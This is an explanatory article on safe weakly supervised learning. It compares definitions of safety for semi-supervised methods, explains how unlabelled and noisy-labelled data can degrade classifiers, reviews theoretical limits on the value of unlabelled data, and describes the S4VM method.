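# Safe weakly supervised learning: keeping noisy and unlabelled data from making a model worse

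## What it means for extra data never to hurt

Weakly supervised learning trains models on data whose labels are missing, coarse or partly wrong. A label is the right answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" on an email or "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray. Ordinary supervised learning needs many correct labels, which are expensive because someone who knows the answer has to write each one. Unlabelled examples are much cheaper. *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (Ying, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of electronic health records, which accumulate in vast numbers every day but need expert clinicians to label them for a particular disease.

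The usual approach is to train on a small set of good labels together with a large amount of noisy or unlabelled data. This often produces a better model than the good labels alone would, but it can also produce a worse one. In *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning*, Li calls a method that rules this out the "Holy Grail" of the field. Researchers call a method safe if it has some guarantee against this harm, but the guarantees differ so much that a method can be safe by one definition and harmful by another.

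### Three kinds of weak supervision

*A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhou) classifies weakly supervised learning by what is wrong with the labels. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) still uses this classification.

- **Incomplete supervision:** only some examples have labels. A company collects a million photographs from the internet and pays people to label a few thousand.
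- **Inexact supervision:** the labels are coarser than the task requires. Each photograph has the label "dog", but nobody has marked where in the picture the dog is.
- **Inaccurate supervision:** some labels are wrong. A tired annotator has tagged a wolf as a dog.

Real collections often have more than one of these faults at once. The standard approach to inexact labels is multi-instance learning, which treats each photograph as a bag of patches and counts the bag as positive if at least one patch is positive. The standard approach to inaccurate labels is label noise learning. One such method compares each example with its neighbours and removes or relabels it if its label disagrees with theirs. Much of the noise comes from crowdsourcing, in which many people label data for small payments.

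Most work on safety concerns incomplete labels, and therefore semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. To show how unlabelled examples can help, Zhou uses one positive point, one negative point and a test point exactly halfway between them. The two labelled points alone give no reason to prefer either label for the test point. But if a cluster of unlabelled points contains both the test point and the positive point, "positive" becomes the sensible prediction. This reasoning assumes that points in the same cluster share a label. The related low-density assumption is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region where data are sparse. Either assumption can be false for a given dataset.

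Many methods use pseudo-labels. A model trained on the labelled examples predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and training then continues as if those predictions were real labels. Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, trace the idea to 1965 and note that it is still the main ingredient of semi-supervised deep learning. The predictions can also come from outside the model. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SADA*, take them from large language models, crowd workers or any other cheap source of uncertain quality. Pseudo-labels may be wrong, so filling in missing labels this way turns an incomplete dataset into an inaccurate one.

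### The baseline, and why safety alone is easy

Here, "worse" means worse than the supervised baseline, which is the model trained only on the reliable labelled data. Schmutz and colleagues call this baseline the complete case, a term from the statistics of missing data. For noisy labels, Li compares with a model trained on a small amount of high-quality labels. Multi-instance learning may have no such clean subset, and there he compares with the naive method that gives every patch the label of its photograph.

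The baseline is a useful comparison only if the labelled examples are a representative sample. Statisticians call this condition missing completely at random, meaning that whether an example is labelled doesn't depend on its features or its true label. If x is the features, y the label and r whether the label was recorded, then p(x, y, r) = p(x, y) p(r). A hospital meets this condition if it picks a tenth of its scans by lottery for a specialist to read. If it sends the specialist only the worrying scans, it violates the condition, and a model trained on those scans will predict disease too often. Matching the baseline then provides little safety, and Schmutz and colleagues concede that their own definition of safety is not straightforward in this case. The condition is also violated by class mismatch, where the unlabelled data contain classes that are absent from the labelled data, as when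 a pool of medical images includes diseases that nobody is trying to diagnose.

Safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a method that ignores the extra data always matches the baseline. Many methods include this option. In the estimator of Shan and colleagues, for instance, setting the weights on the predicted labels to zero gives the estimate from labelled data alone. A useful requirement is therefore that a method never does worse than the baseline and sometimes does better.

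Early on, Li and Zhou (2010), in *S4VM*, asked for "safe" methods, meaning ones that often improve performance and rarely degrade it. They proposed S4VM, a safe version of the semi-supervised support vector machine, which is a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two classes and uses unlabelled points to find it. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*, formalize the requirement of improvement by asking that the method strictly beat the baseline for at least one possible set of true labels.

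### What to measure, and on which examples

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. *Semi-supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) defines the risk of a model h as its expected loss over the whole population, R(h) = E[l(h(X), Y)]. We can't compute this true risk because we have only a sample of the population. The empirical risk is the average loss over that sample.

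Training usually minimises a surrogate loss, such as the hinge, logistic or squared loss, instead of the error rate. A small change to a model usually flips no predictions, so the error rate stays flat and then jumps, which doesn't show an optimiser how to adjust the model. A surrogate loss is smoother. For two classes, coded +1 and −1, these losses depend on the margin, which is the true label times the model's score. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the model is also confident. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin).

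A guarantee about the surrogate loss does not guarantee fewer errors, because a model can have a lower loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose one model has a margin of 0.1 on each of four examples. It makes no errors, and its average hinge loss is 0.9. A second model, with margins of 2, 2, 2 and −0.2, gets one of the four examples wrong, but its average hinge loss is only 0.3.

Krijthe and Loog nevertheless think semi-supervised methods should be judged by the surrogate loss. In their view, a semi-supervised version of logistic regression is still meant to minimise logistic loss, using more data. Judged by error rate, it might beat the supervised version only because it had implicitly switched to another surrogate that tracks errors better, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the unlabelled data. This is a good argument if the question is whether unlabelled data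 help, but it is less reassuring to someone deploying the classifier, who cares about errors rather than logistic loss.

It also matters whether a method is scored on the unlabelled examples supplied in training (transductive evaluation) or on new ones (inductive evaluation). An archivist who wants to sort a fixed collection of 50,000 photographs has a transductive problem, while the maker of a phone app that must sort photographs not yet taken has an inductive one. S4VM is transductive and produces no classifier that can be used on new examples. R Documentation's *S4VM*, the manual page for a later implementation, describes the name as "a bit of a misnomer" because the method returns only labels for the given unlabelled points.

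Krijthe and Loog also work transductively. They defend this choice by noting that their results continue to hold as the pool of unlabelled examples grows and comes to resemble the population. This defence is reasonable for a large pool drawn from the population of interest, but weaker for a pool of a few hundred examples.

### Who means what by "safe"

The problem was known before the term "safe" was applied to it. Li credits Cozman and colleagues with pointing out in 2003 that extra data could make performance worse. Three groups have since done much of the work on guarantees, and they differ on what a guarantee should provide.

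Zhou, Li and their group at Nanjing University start from the fact that a few labels usually leave several plausible answers open. In *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* (Li and Zhou, 2011), these answers are different low-density boundaries. In Li's later, more general scheme, they are combinations of base learners, the individual models whose predictions an ensemble combines. In both cases, the answers form a candidate set of labellings that might be true, and the method guards against all of them. It does this with a maximin choice, taking the option whose worst-case gain over the baseline is largest. The guarantee holds if the truth is in the candidate set. *Safe semi-supervised learning* (Li and Liang, 2019) treats this uncertainty about the model as one of three safety problems, alongside poor data and the variety of performance measures that users care about. For poor data,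 the Nanjing group weights each unlabelled example and uses the labelled data to check whether the weighted examples help.

Loog and his co-workers at Delft University of Technology object to the assumption about the truth. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (2015) claims safe improvements for least squares classification without the low-density assumption, which S4VM needs for its provable gains. The Delft candidate set contains every labelling that the unlabelled points could have. Krijthe and Loog hold that only a standard this strict can rule out harm on the particular dataset someone has.

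Statisticians who study missing data treat an unlabelled example as a record with one missing value, the label. Schmutz and colleagues adapt statistical techniques for incomplete records, as does the Wisconsin work of Shan and of Ying and colleagues. Most of these methods use the labelled sample to measure the error in a prediction or penalty and remove it. These researchers judge safety by bias and variance across repeated samples.

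Between them these groups use "safe" in at least five senses.

| What the guarantee covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| No lower accuracy on the given unlabelled points, if the truth is in the candidate set | Li and Zhou |
| No higher loss on the labelled and unlabelled points together, for every possible labelling | Krijthe and Loog |
| An unbiased estimate with no greater variance, in large samples | Schmutz and colleagues; Shan and colleagues |
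| No higher loss on the labelled training data | Li |
| Not significantly worse in tests across datasets | Li and Zhou |

Safety in the first sense is guaranteed only if its assumption holds, and in Li and Zhou's own experiments a low-density boundary seldom matched the truth. S4VM still did well, which the theorem therefore can't explain. Li and Zhou suggest that the reason is the general benefit of combining several models.

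In the second sense, the guarantee is unconditional, but it can be achieved in fewer cases. The method must do no worse than the baseline under every possible labelling of the unlabelled data, and with two classes and ten unlabelled points there are 1,024 labellings. Krijthe and Loog proved that for some common losses, including logistic loss, no method that differs from the baseline can do this, though it is sometimes possible for squared loss.

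An estimate is unbiased if it averages to the true value over many fresh samples, and its variance measures how widely it scatters across those samples. Suppose that 20% of patients have some disease and five clinics each estimate the percentage. Using only labelled records, they get 14, 26, 20, 17 and 23. With unlabelled records added, they get 18, 22, 23, 18 and 19. Both sets average 20, but the second varies less, so the extra data were safe in the third sense. Even so, they moved the third clinic's estimate from exactly right to three points too high. A guarantee about variance applies to the procedure over many samples, so extra data can still make a single user's estimate worse.

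Some definitions of safety are weaker. When the goal is prediction, Shan and colleagues guarantee that the excess risk, the gap to the best model of its type, shrinks at least as fast as the baseline's, but it could still stay twice as large. Schmutz and colleagues have the loosest definition. They call a method safe if its theoretical guarantees are "similar or stronger" than the baseline's. Read broadly, this would include a method that is only guaranteed to reach the right answer eventually, as the baseline is.

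The fourth sense is the least demanding. Li states it for a deep learning method that weights its unlabelled examples, in a theorem that the method's loss on the labelled training data is never higher than the baseline's. But he defines the baseline as the model that minimises that loss, so the theorem only shows that the two losses are equal. Equal training loss is weak evidence of how the method will do on new data, since a large neural network can fit a small labelled set almost perfectly and still generalise badly. Li gives a separate bound for new data.

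The last sense is empirical. In 2011 Li and Zhou compared S4VM with an ordinary support vector machine on 23 datasets, repeating each comparison 30 times and applying a paired t-test at the 95% level. An older semi-supervised method, TSVM, was significantly worse than the baseline in 12 cases with ten labels and in 17 with a hundred. The faster of the two S4VM variants was never significantly worse. That is a real difference between the methods, but a method can still lose accuracy without the loss being statistically significant. On a dataset of liver disorders, with a hundred labels and a linear model, average accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%, and the result was counted as a tie.

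The claim also weakened over the years. According to the 2010 abstract, S4VM never degrades performance. The journal version, *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt* (2015), aimed for methods that do not "significantly reduce" it. Schmutz and colleagues object to any empirical notion of safety. People want semi-supervised learning where labels are scarce, so few labels are available to test whether it did harm.

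### Passing one test and failing another

The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of correct answers on a problem with three equally common classes.

| | Labelled training examples | Given unlabelled examples | New examples | Worst class among the new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Method A | 100 | 84 | 78 | 68 |
| Method B | 100 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
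| Method C | 100 | 85 | 85 | 55 |

Method A beats the baseline on the unlabelled examples it trained with and loses on new ones, so it suits the archivist but not the maker of the phone app. Its 84% also wouldn't satisfy a guarantee that counted errors and covered every possible labelling, because Method A disagrees with the baseline on some of the unlabelled examples. If the baseline were right about all of those, Method A would have done worse.

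Method B does worse than the baseline on all the data that matters, but matches it on the labelled training data. It therefore passes the fourth test in the earlier table if accuracy is used in place of loss.

Method C is harder to judge because its average is five points higher than the baseline's, on both old and new examples, but it can still do worse on some classes. Suppose the baseline scores 90, 80 and 70 on the three classes of new examples and Method C scores 100, 100 and 55. Any measure that totals over all the examples will show an improvement, but if the third class is patients with a rare cancer, or speakers of one dialect, those people are worse off than they would be without the extra data.

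Unlabelled data can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes. Schmutz and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using 10,000 labels. A modified version of FixMatch, a popular pseudo-label method, raised accuracy from the baseline's 62.62% to 69.28%, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 28% to 23%. The class at 23% had scored at least 28% under the baseline, so it lost at least five points.

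The drop comes from a single run, and CIFAR-100 has only 100 test photographs per class, so it could amount to as few as five pictures. It did not occur with the original FixMatch, which had an average accuracy of 71.93% and a worst-class accuracy of 29%. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, even the modified version raised worst-class accuracy, from about 70% to 82%.

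## How unlabelled and noisy data make a model worse

Some of the harm from extra data comes from chance and shrinks as more data are added. Other harm persists or grows with more data, because the extra examples bias the model towards the wrong answer.

### A model of the wrong form

Cozman and Cohen explain one such pull in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006). They study generative classifiers, which use parameters θ to assign a joint probability p(x, y | θ) to every combination of features x and label y. To classify a new x, such a classifier picks the label with the highest joint probability.

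These classifiers can use unlabelled examples directly, because summing the joint probability over the possible labels gives p(x | θ), the probability of the features alone. Maximum likelihood training picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable. Each labelled example contributes log p(x, y | θ) to the total, and each unlabelled one contributes log p(x | θ). If a fraction λ of the examples have labels, then with unlimited data the fitted parameters maximise

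λ E[log p(X, Y | θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(X | θ)].

Since p(x, y | θ) is p(x | θ) times p(y | x, θ), this is the same as

E[log p(X | θ)] + λ E[log p(Y | X, θ)].

Only the second term measures how well the model predicts labels from features. If one example in a hundred has a label, that term gets a hundredth of the weight of the first, so training fits the model almost entirely to the distribution of the features.

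If some θ describes the population exactly, it maximises both terms, and unlabelled data help to estimate it. If no θ describes it exactly, different parameters can maximise the two terms. As the share of unlabelled data grows, the fitted parameters move smoothly from the values that labelled data alone would give towards those that unlabelled data alone would give. If the latter values make a worse classifier, enough unlabelled data will harm the model.

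Cozman and Cohen illustrate this with the invented problem of predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Half the babies are girls. Of the mothers carrying girls, 80% have no craving, compared with 10% of those carrying boys. Weight gain depends only on craving, with 70% of mothers without a craving and 20% of mothers with one gaining less than 15 pounds. The best rule ignores weight, predicts a boy if the mother has a craving and a girl otherwise, and is wrong 15% of the time.

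Now suppose the model is naive Bayes, which assumes that features are unrelated within each class. Here it wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated among mothers of girls and among mothers of boys. The model already has the correct craving figures and must estimate the share of mothers in each group who gain little weight. Labelled data give the true shares, 60% for mothers of girls and 25% for mothers of boys, and the resulting predictions match the best rule despite the false assumption.

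Unlabelled data don't include the baby's sex, but they do show a strong link between craving and weight. The model can account for that link only through sex, so it has to exaggerate how much weight gain differs between mothers of girls and mothers of boys. Write g and b for the two shares. Eight in nine mothers without a craving are carrying girls, as are two in eleven mothers with one, so fitting the unlabelled data requires

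(8/9)g + (1/9)b = 0.7 and (2/11)g + (9/11)b = 0.2.

The solution is g = 0.78 and b = 0.07. The model now reproduces the unlabelled data perfectly, but its predictions are worse.

| Mother | True chance of a girl | Model from labelled data | Model from mostly unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No craving, low gain | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| No craving, high gain | 89% | 81% | 55% |
| Craving, low gain | 18% | 35% | 71% |
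| Craving, high gain | 18% | 11% | 5% |

In the third row the prediction switches from boy to girl, which raises the error rate from 15% to 22%.

Unlabelled data can make a wrong model better or worse, so knowing that a model is wrong isn't enough to tell whether they will hurt it. In another of their examples, the classes are two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and the model ignores a correlation between the features in one of them. With a correlation of 0.8, the error rises from 7.4% in the labelled limit to 8.1% in the unlabelled one. With a correlation of −0.8, the unlabelled data move the boundary closer to the best one available to the model.

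Cozman and Cohen also trained naive Bayes classifiers with 30, 300 or 3,000 labels and up to about 10,000 unlabelled records. On artificial data that satisfied the model's assumption, more unlabelled data always helped. On data with ten features, where each feature could also depend on one other feature, more unlabelled data made the classifiers worse. On Adult, a standard census dataset, unlabelled data helped when there were 30 labels but hurt when there were many more labels.

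The Adult result reflects a trade-off between bias and variance. With 30 labels, the baseline's estimates vary so much that more stable estimates are an improvement even if they are biased. With thousands of labels, the baseline's estimates already vary little, so the bias outweighs any gain in stability. This kind of harm is therefore most likely where the baseline is already good.

A model that fits the data better can remove the harm, but choosing one can be difficult. In another chapter of the same book, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell separate Reuters news articles on one topic from all the others. The other articles cover up to 89 categories, too varied for one simple distribution, so the researchers let the model divide them into as many as 40 groups. With the number of groups that worked best on the test set, training with unlabelled data beat ordinary naive Bayes on all ten topics.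 In practice, the test set can't be used to make that choice. When the researchers chose the number by cross-validation on the training data, four of the ten topics scored below ordinary naive Bayes, by up to 1.4 points.

### Pseudo-labels that reinforce their own errors

Neural networks are much more flexible than naive Bayes, but pseudo-labels can harm them in a different way. When a network predicts a wrong label, the next round of training reinforces that prediction. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias".

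Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives a photograph of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label. Under this loss, the push on the network's score for "cat" equals the label's value (1 for cat, 0 for dog) minus the current probability. The true label would give a push of −0.6, which lowers the score. A hard pseudo-label, which records the photograph simply as "cat", gives a push of +0.4, so the network becomes more confident in its mistake. A soft pseudo-label that keeps the 60% gives no push, so it does no harm, but the network learns nothing from it. Arazo and colleagues use soft pseudo-labels and provide the missing push by adding a penalty on uncertain predictions.

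The real labels can correct such mistakes, but they are heavily outnumbered. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and training batches of 100 images, each batch contains about one labelled image. The simplest version of the method then misclassified 52.44% of validation images, whereas a network trained on the 500 labels alone misclassified 43.64% of test images. The comparison is rough, because the images differ and the supervised network also benefited from extra training techniques. With 4,000 labels, the same method helped, with an error rate of 11.40% compared with 19.26% for the supervised network.

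Using mixup and putting at least 16 labelled images in every batch removed most of the problem. Mixup trains the model on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages overconfidence. With 500 labels, mixup alone cut the validation error to 32.10%, the extra labelled images alone cut it to 35.08%, and the two together cut it to 13.68%.

The repair was fragile, however. With a different network design, the same two changes left the error at 29.50% until the team added further techniques. The result also depended on the weights of two penalties, the one on uncertain predictions and another that discourages putting every image in one class. Across the settings that Arazo and colleagues tried with 500 labels, the error ranged from 12.88% to 83.96%. They could see this because they had 5,000 labelled validation images, ten times the number of training labels. Someone with only 500 labels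 in total might not notice that they had chosen a bad setting.

Early mistakes matter most because they feed back into training for the longest time. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and reports that the bias is worse when there are fewer labels. Adding pseudo-labels obtained by clustering the images helped more when they were added early in training.

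The starting accuracy also differs between classes, which helps to explain why some can lose accuracy while the average rises. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, study methods that train a network to give the same answer for several altered copies of an image. The network tends to settle on the right answer in classes the baseline handles well, but may settle on a wrong one in classes the baseline handles badly. In one test with 25 labels for each CIFAR-10 class, accuracy rose on cars but stayed low on dogs. When five classes, including dogs, had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

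Zhu and colleagues support this with an error bound for a simplified procedure, in which the baseline labels all the unlabelled data once and a second model trains on the result. They regard this procedure as a worst case, because repeated rounds of labelling may correct some of the errors.

### Noisy labels that move the decision threshold

Wrong labels can do harm without any feedback loop. Let η(x) be the probability that an example with features x is truly positive. Suppose that a fraction a of positives have "negative" in the records and a fraction b of negatives have "positive", regardless of their features. An example then has "positive" in the records either because it is positive and its label did not flip, or because it is negative and its label did. The probability of a recorded positive is therefore

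η̃(x) = (1 − a)η(x) + b(1 − η(x)) = b + (1 − a − b)η(x).

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves an equivalent formula for the probabilities that a classifier learns from noisy labels. A classifier that minimises errors on the recorded labels predicts "positive" when η̃(x) is above 0.5. If a + b is less than 1, this happens when

η(x) > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b).

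Suppose a clinic's records miss 40% of the patients who have a disease and never include a false diagnosis, so that a = 0.4 and b = 0. The threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A patient whose symptoms imply a 75% chance of disease has only a 45% chance of a recorded diagnosis, so the classifier predicts no disease. That prediction is wrong for 75% of such patients, whereas predicting disease would be wrong for 25%. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't correct the error, because it only makes the 45% estimate more precise.

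If both kinds of error are equally common (a = b = τ), the threshold stays at (0.5 − τ)/(1 − 2τ) = 0.5 for any τ below 0.5. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same result by showing that η̃(x) − 0.5 = (1 − 2τ)(η(x) − 0.5), so η̃(x) − 0.5 and η(x) − 0.5 have the same sign.

But this result concerns the true probabilities, which a classifier can learn exactly only from unlimited data. A 40% noise rate turns a 75% chance of disease into a 55% chance of a recorded diagnosis. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes roughly 33 times as many patients as distinguishing 75% from 50%. With a fixed number of records, a classifier trained on symmetric noise will therefore make more mistakes than one trained on clean labels, even though its threshold is right.

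The choice of loss can also cause trouble if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. The same paper shows that symmetric noise multiplies the average loss by 1 − 2τ and adds τ times the average sum of the losses on a label and its opposite. For the 0-1 loss, this sum is always 1 because exactly one of the two labels makes the prediction wrong. Every model's loss is therefore scaled by the same factor and increased by the same constant, so the best model stays the best. For the hinge loss, the sum is 2 for margins between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range. The added term therefore penalises confident models more than cautious ones and can change which model has the lowest loss.

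When flips depend only on the class, they do not change the ranking of examples, because η̃(x) rises whenever η(x) does. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes this point for particle data and concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. In the clinic, the right threshold on the recorded probabilities is 0.3, because the flips turn a true probability of 0.5 into 0.3.

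Finding that cut requires the flip rates, which usually can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. Suppose 45% of patients with certain symptoms have a recorded diagnosis. The records may be perfect, in which case the true rate is 45% and the best prediction is "healthy", or they may miss 40% of cases, in which case the true rate is 75% and the best prediction is "ill". *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that this ambiguity affects most problems with noisy labels, with exceptions that include some problems with two equally common classes. Outside information, such as a small set of reliable labels, can resolve it.

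If the flip rates vary with the features, even the ranking can be wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives the general formula, in which each example has its own flip rates. Suppose scans miss 60% of tumours in dense tissue and none in other tissue. A patient with dense tissue and a 90% chance of a tumour then has a 36% chance of a recorded one, while a patient without dense tissue and with a 50% chance of a tumour still has a 50% chance of a recorded one. Ranking by recorded tumours makes the second patient seem more likely to be ill, and no single threshold can correct this. Pseudo-labels have this kind of noise, since a model makes more mistakes on some examples than on others.

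### How much unlabelled data can help without assumptions

Noisy labels provide some evidence about the true labels, but unlabelled examples provide none unless we assume some connection between the examples and their labels. Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), studied how much unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed without such an assumption. They gave the semi-supervised learner an unrealistic advantage, exact knowledge of the feature distribution, so that any limit they found would also apply to learners with only a sample of unlabelled data.

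The simplest case has one feature and a true threshold, with every example below it positive and every example above it negative. A cautious supervised learner puts its boundary at the highest positive example it has seen. It needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels to get an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. A semi-supervised learner instead puts its boundary at the point that splits the population between that example and the lowest negative one in half. It needs about half as many labels. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the bounds are 300 labels for the supervised learner and 185 for the semi-supervised one.

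Ben-David and colleagues also proved that for small errors no semi-supervised learner can do much better than this in the worst case. We can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one by stretching some parts of the feature axis and squeezing others, and a threshold will still be a threshold. So if the threshold could be anywhere, a distribution with two obvious clusters is no easier than one with none. They found a similar constant-factor limit when no threshold fits the labels perfectly, and conjectured that such limits hold for every class of models.

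Five years later, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi showed in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013) that the conjecture is too strong. They studied problems in which some model in the class is exactly right, and allowed the supervised learner twice the error of the semi-supervised one. If the class is finite and includes the two constant models, each of which gives every example the same label, unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of models. Many infinite classes have a similar limit, which depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This limit also grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks, so it is looser than the conjecture. If the VC dimension is infinite, the reduction can be unlimited.

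Their example of an unlimited reduction in the labels needed uses long strings of zeros and ones. The label is always the digit at one particular position, but the learner doesn't know which. Most positions almost always contain zero. The learner can identify these positions from unlabelled strings and treat them all as one option, "always predict zero". This leaves so few options that a modest number of labels is enough to choose between them. A supervised learner has to find the position from labelled strings alone, and the number it needs grows without limit as the strings get longer.

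The two results agree in part. Darnstädt and colleagues largely confirm the limit for simple classes, and their counterexample also relies on strong prior knowledge, namely that the label is one of the digits. Mey and Loog describe later work by Golovnev and colleagues on learning without such knowledge. If there are finitely many possible examples and any labelling of them could be the true one, unlabelled data do not reduce the number of labelled examples needed, provided the supervised learner is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure. When any labelling is possible, the labels seen so far give no information about the labels of other examples.

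### What a method assumes when it departs from the baseline

Except under some surrogate losses, any method that departs from the baseline risks performing worse. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how labels relate to features. The baseline relies on assumptions too, but safety is defined relative to the baseline, so only the method's additional assumptions can invalidate the guarantee.

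The usual choice is the low-density assumption. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can mislead even when each class really is a single cluster. In their example, the negatives follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the positives follow one centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally common. The best boundary is at about 1.66, where the two curves cross, but the data are sparsest at about 2.36, because the wider curve spreads far into the space between the centres. Moving the boundary to the sparsest point raises the error rate from about 8.5% to 10.7%. (They give the errors as 0.17 and 0.21, which are the two classes' error rates added together.)

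In a second, more extreme example, the curves have centres at 0 and 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1, so they merge into a single hump. The best boundary is at 1, where the data are densest. Even a method that considers several low-density boundaries would miss it.

Knowing how the data arose can make an assumption more credible. Mey and Loog report an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that unlabelled data can help with prediction when the label causes the features, but not when the features cause the label. A disease causes its symptoms, so clusters of symptoms may help show who has the disease. Risk factors such as smoking cause disease, but we can't learn how dangerous they are from how common they are. Even when the label causes the features, the clusters may not match the labels, for instance if some clusters correspond to diseases absent from the labelled data.

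Testing the assumption on the data is harder, because the assumption concerns labels and so a test needs labelled examples. Mey and Loog conjecture that such a test would probably need as many labels as training a good supervised classifier, which would defeat its purpose. They point to work by Azizyan and colleagues on a method that learns much faster if its assumption is true and does worse by only a limited amount if it is false.

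## Choosing predictions that hold up under several possible decision boundaries

When there are too few labels to confirm an assumption, a method can still avoid relying on a single decision boundary based on it. Li and Zhou's S4VM does this by choosing predictions that hold up under several low-density boundaries. These boundaries can classify a large share of the unlabelled points differently, so choosing the wrong one can cause many errors.

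### Boundaries through sparse regions

A support vector machine (SVM) gives each example x a score f(x) and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The boundary is where the score is zero. An ordinary SVM trains on labelled examples alone and chooses the f that minimises

½‖w‖² + C₁ Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)).

Here w is the vector of weights in f, and the sum is the total hinge loss on the labelled examples. A small ‖w‖ means a wide gap between the classes, and C₁ sets how much the labelled examples count relative to the width of the gap. The ordinary SVM is the baseline for S4VM.

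The semi-supervised version adds a term for the unlabelled examples,

C₂ Σ max(0, 1 − ŷⱼf(xⱼ)),

in which each ŷⱼ is a guessed label that training chooses together with f. The guess with the lowest loss is the one that matches the sign of the score, so the loss on an unlabelled example comes to max(0, 1 − |f(xⱼ)|). Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008), in *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, use a squared version of this loss to show how unlabelled data move the boundary. The loss is highest for a point on the boundary and zero for a point outside the gap, so training pushes the boundary into regions with few points.

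Training could also lower this loss by putting every unlabelled point on the same side of the boundary and far from it. To prevent that, these methods add a balance constraint, which keeps the proportion of positives among the guessed labels close to the proportion among the real labels.

In their 2006 book, Chapelle and colleagues defend the low-density assumption with the example of handwritten digits. An image on the boundary between 0 and 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. They also note that the assumption is equivalent to the cluster assumption, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two and put the halves in different classes. Under either assumption, a class can consist of several clusters.

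They argue more generally that people would probably never have distinguished two classes if the objects formed a dense continuum. This is plausible for digits but not for every category. Blood pressure readings form a continuum, yet doctors define high blood pressure by a cutoff, and many patients have readings close to it.

### Why the best-looking boundary can be wrong

The guessed labels make the objective hard to minimise. TSVM, the older method that Li and Zhou use for comparison, starts from the ordinary SVM's predictions. It swaps a positive guess with a negative one whenever this lowers the objective, retrains, and gradually increases C₂. It can get stuck at a local minimum, where no swap lowers the objective even though a very different labelling would.

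Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi think that local minima explain much of the variation in how well these methods perform. They compared several methods with an exact search for the lowest objective. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the exact solution made no errors, while TSVM got 68.8% of the points wrong. On a small image dataset, the error rates were 0% for the exact solution and 56.7% for TSVM. Exact search was feasible because these datasets had at most 200 examples. *Optimization meets Machine Learning* (2023) proposes a newer exact algorithm but acknowledges that semi-supervised SVMs are still not guaranteed to beat ordinary ones.

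Li and Zhou agree that local minima are a problem, but add that with so little training data, even the boundary with the lowest objective may be wrong. In the earlier example of two bell curves with different widths, the sparsest point isn't the best place for the boundary, so better optimisation would only find the wrong boundary more reliably.

Results from the 2006 book show that TSVM can fail even when the clusters match the classes. The artificial datasets g241c and g241d were both built so that no cluster mixes the two classes. With ten labels, TSVM cut the error rate on g241c from 47.3% to 24.7%, but raised it on g241d from 46.7% to 50.1%. With a hundred labels, it lowered the error rate on both. TSVM could have failed on g241d because it got stuck in a local minimum, or because ten labels were too few to choose between the possible boundaries.

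### How S4VM chooses its predictions

S4VM first generates a set of candidate labellings, each from a different low-density boundary. The faster of Li and Zhou's two methods for doing this starts from 100 random labellings of the unlabelled points. For each one, it alternates between training an SVM and updating the guessed labels until nothing changes. It then sorts the results into ten groups of similar labellings and keeps the labelling with the lowest objective value from each group.

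The slower method is simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape local minima. It searches for three boundaries at once and adds a penalty of 100,000 whenever two of them classify at least 97.5% of the unlabelled points the same way. Both methods are designed to find varied boundaries, because ten nearly identical candidates would offer little more protection than one.

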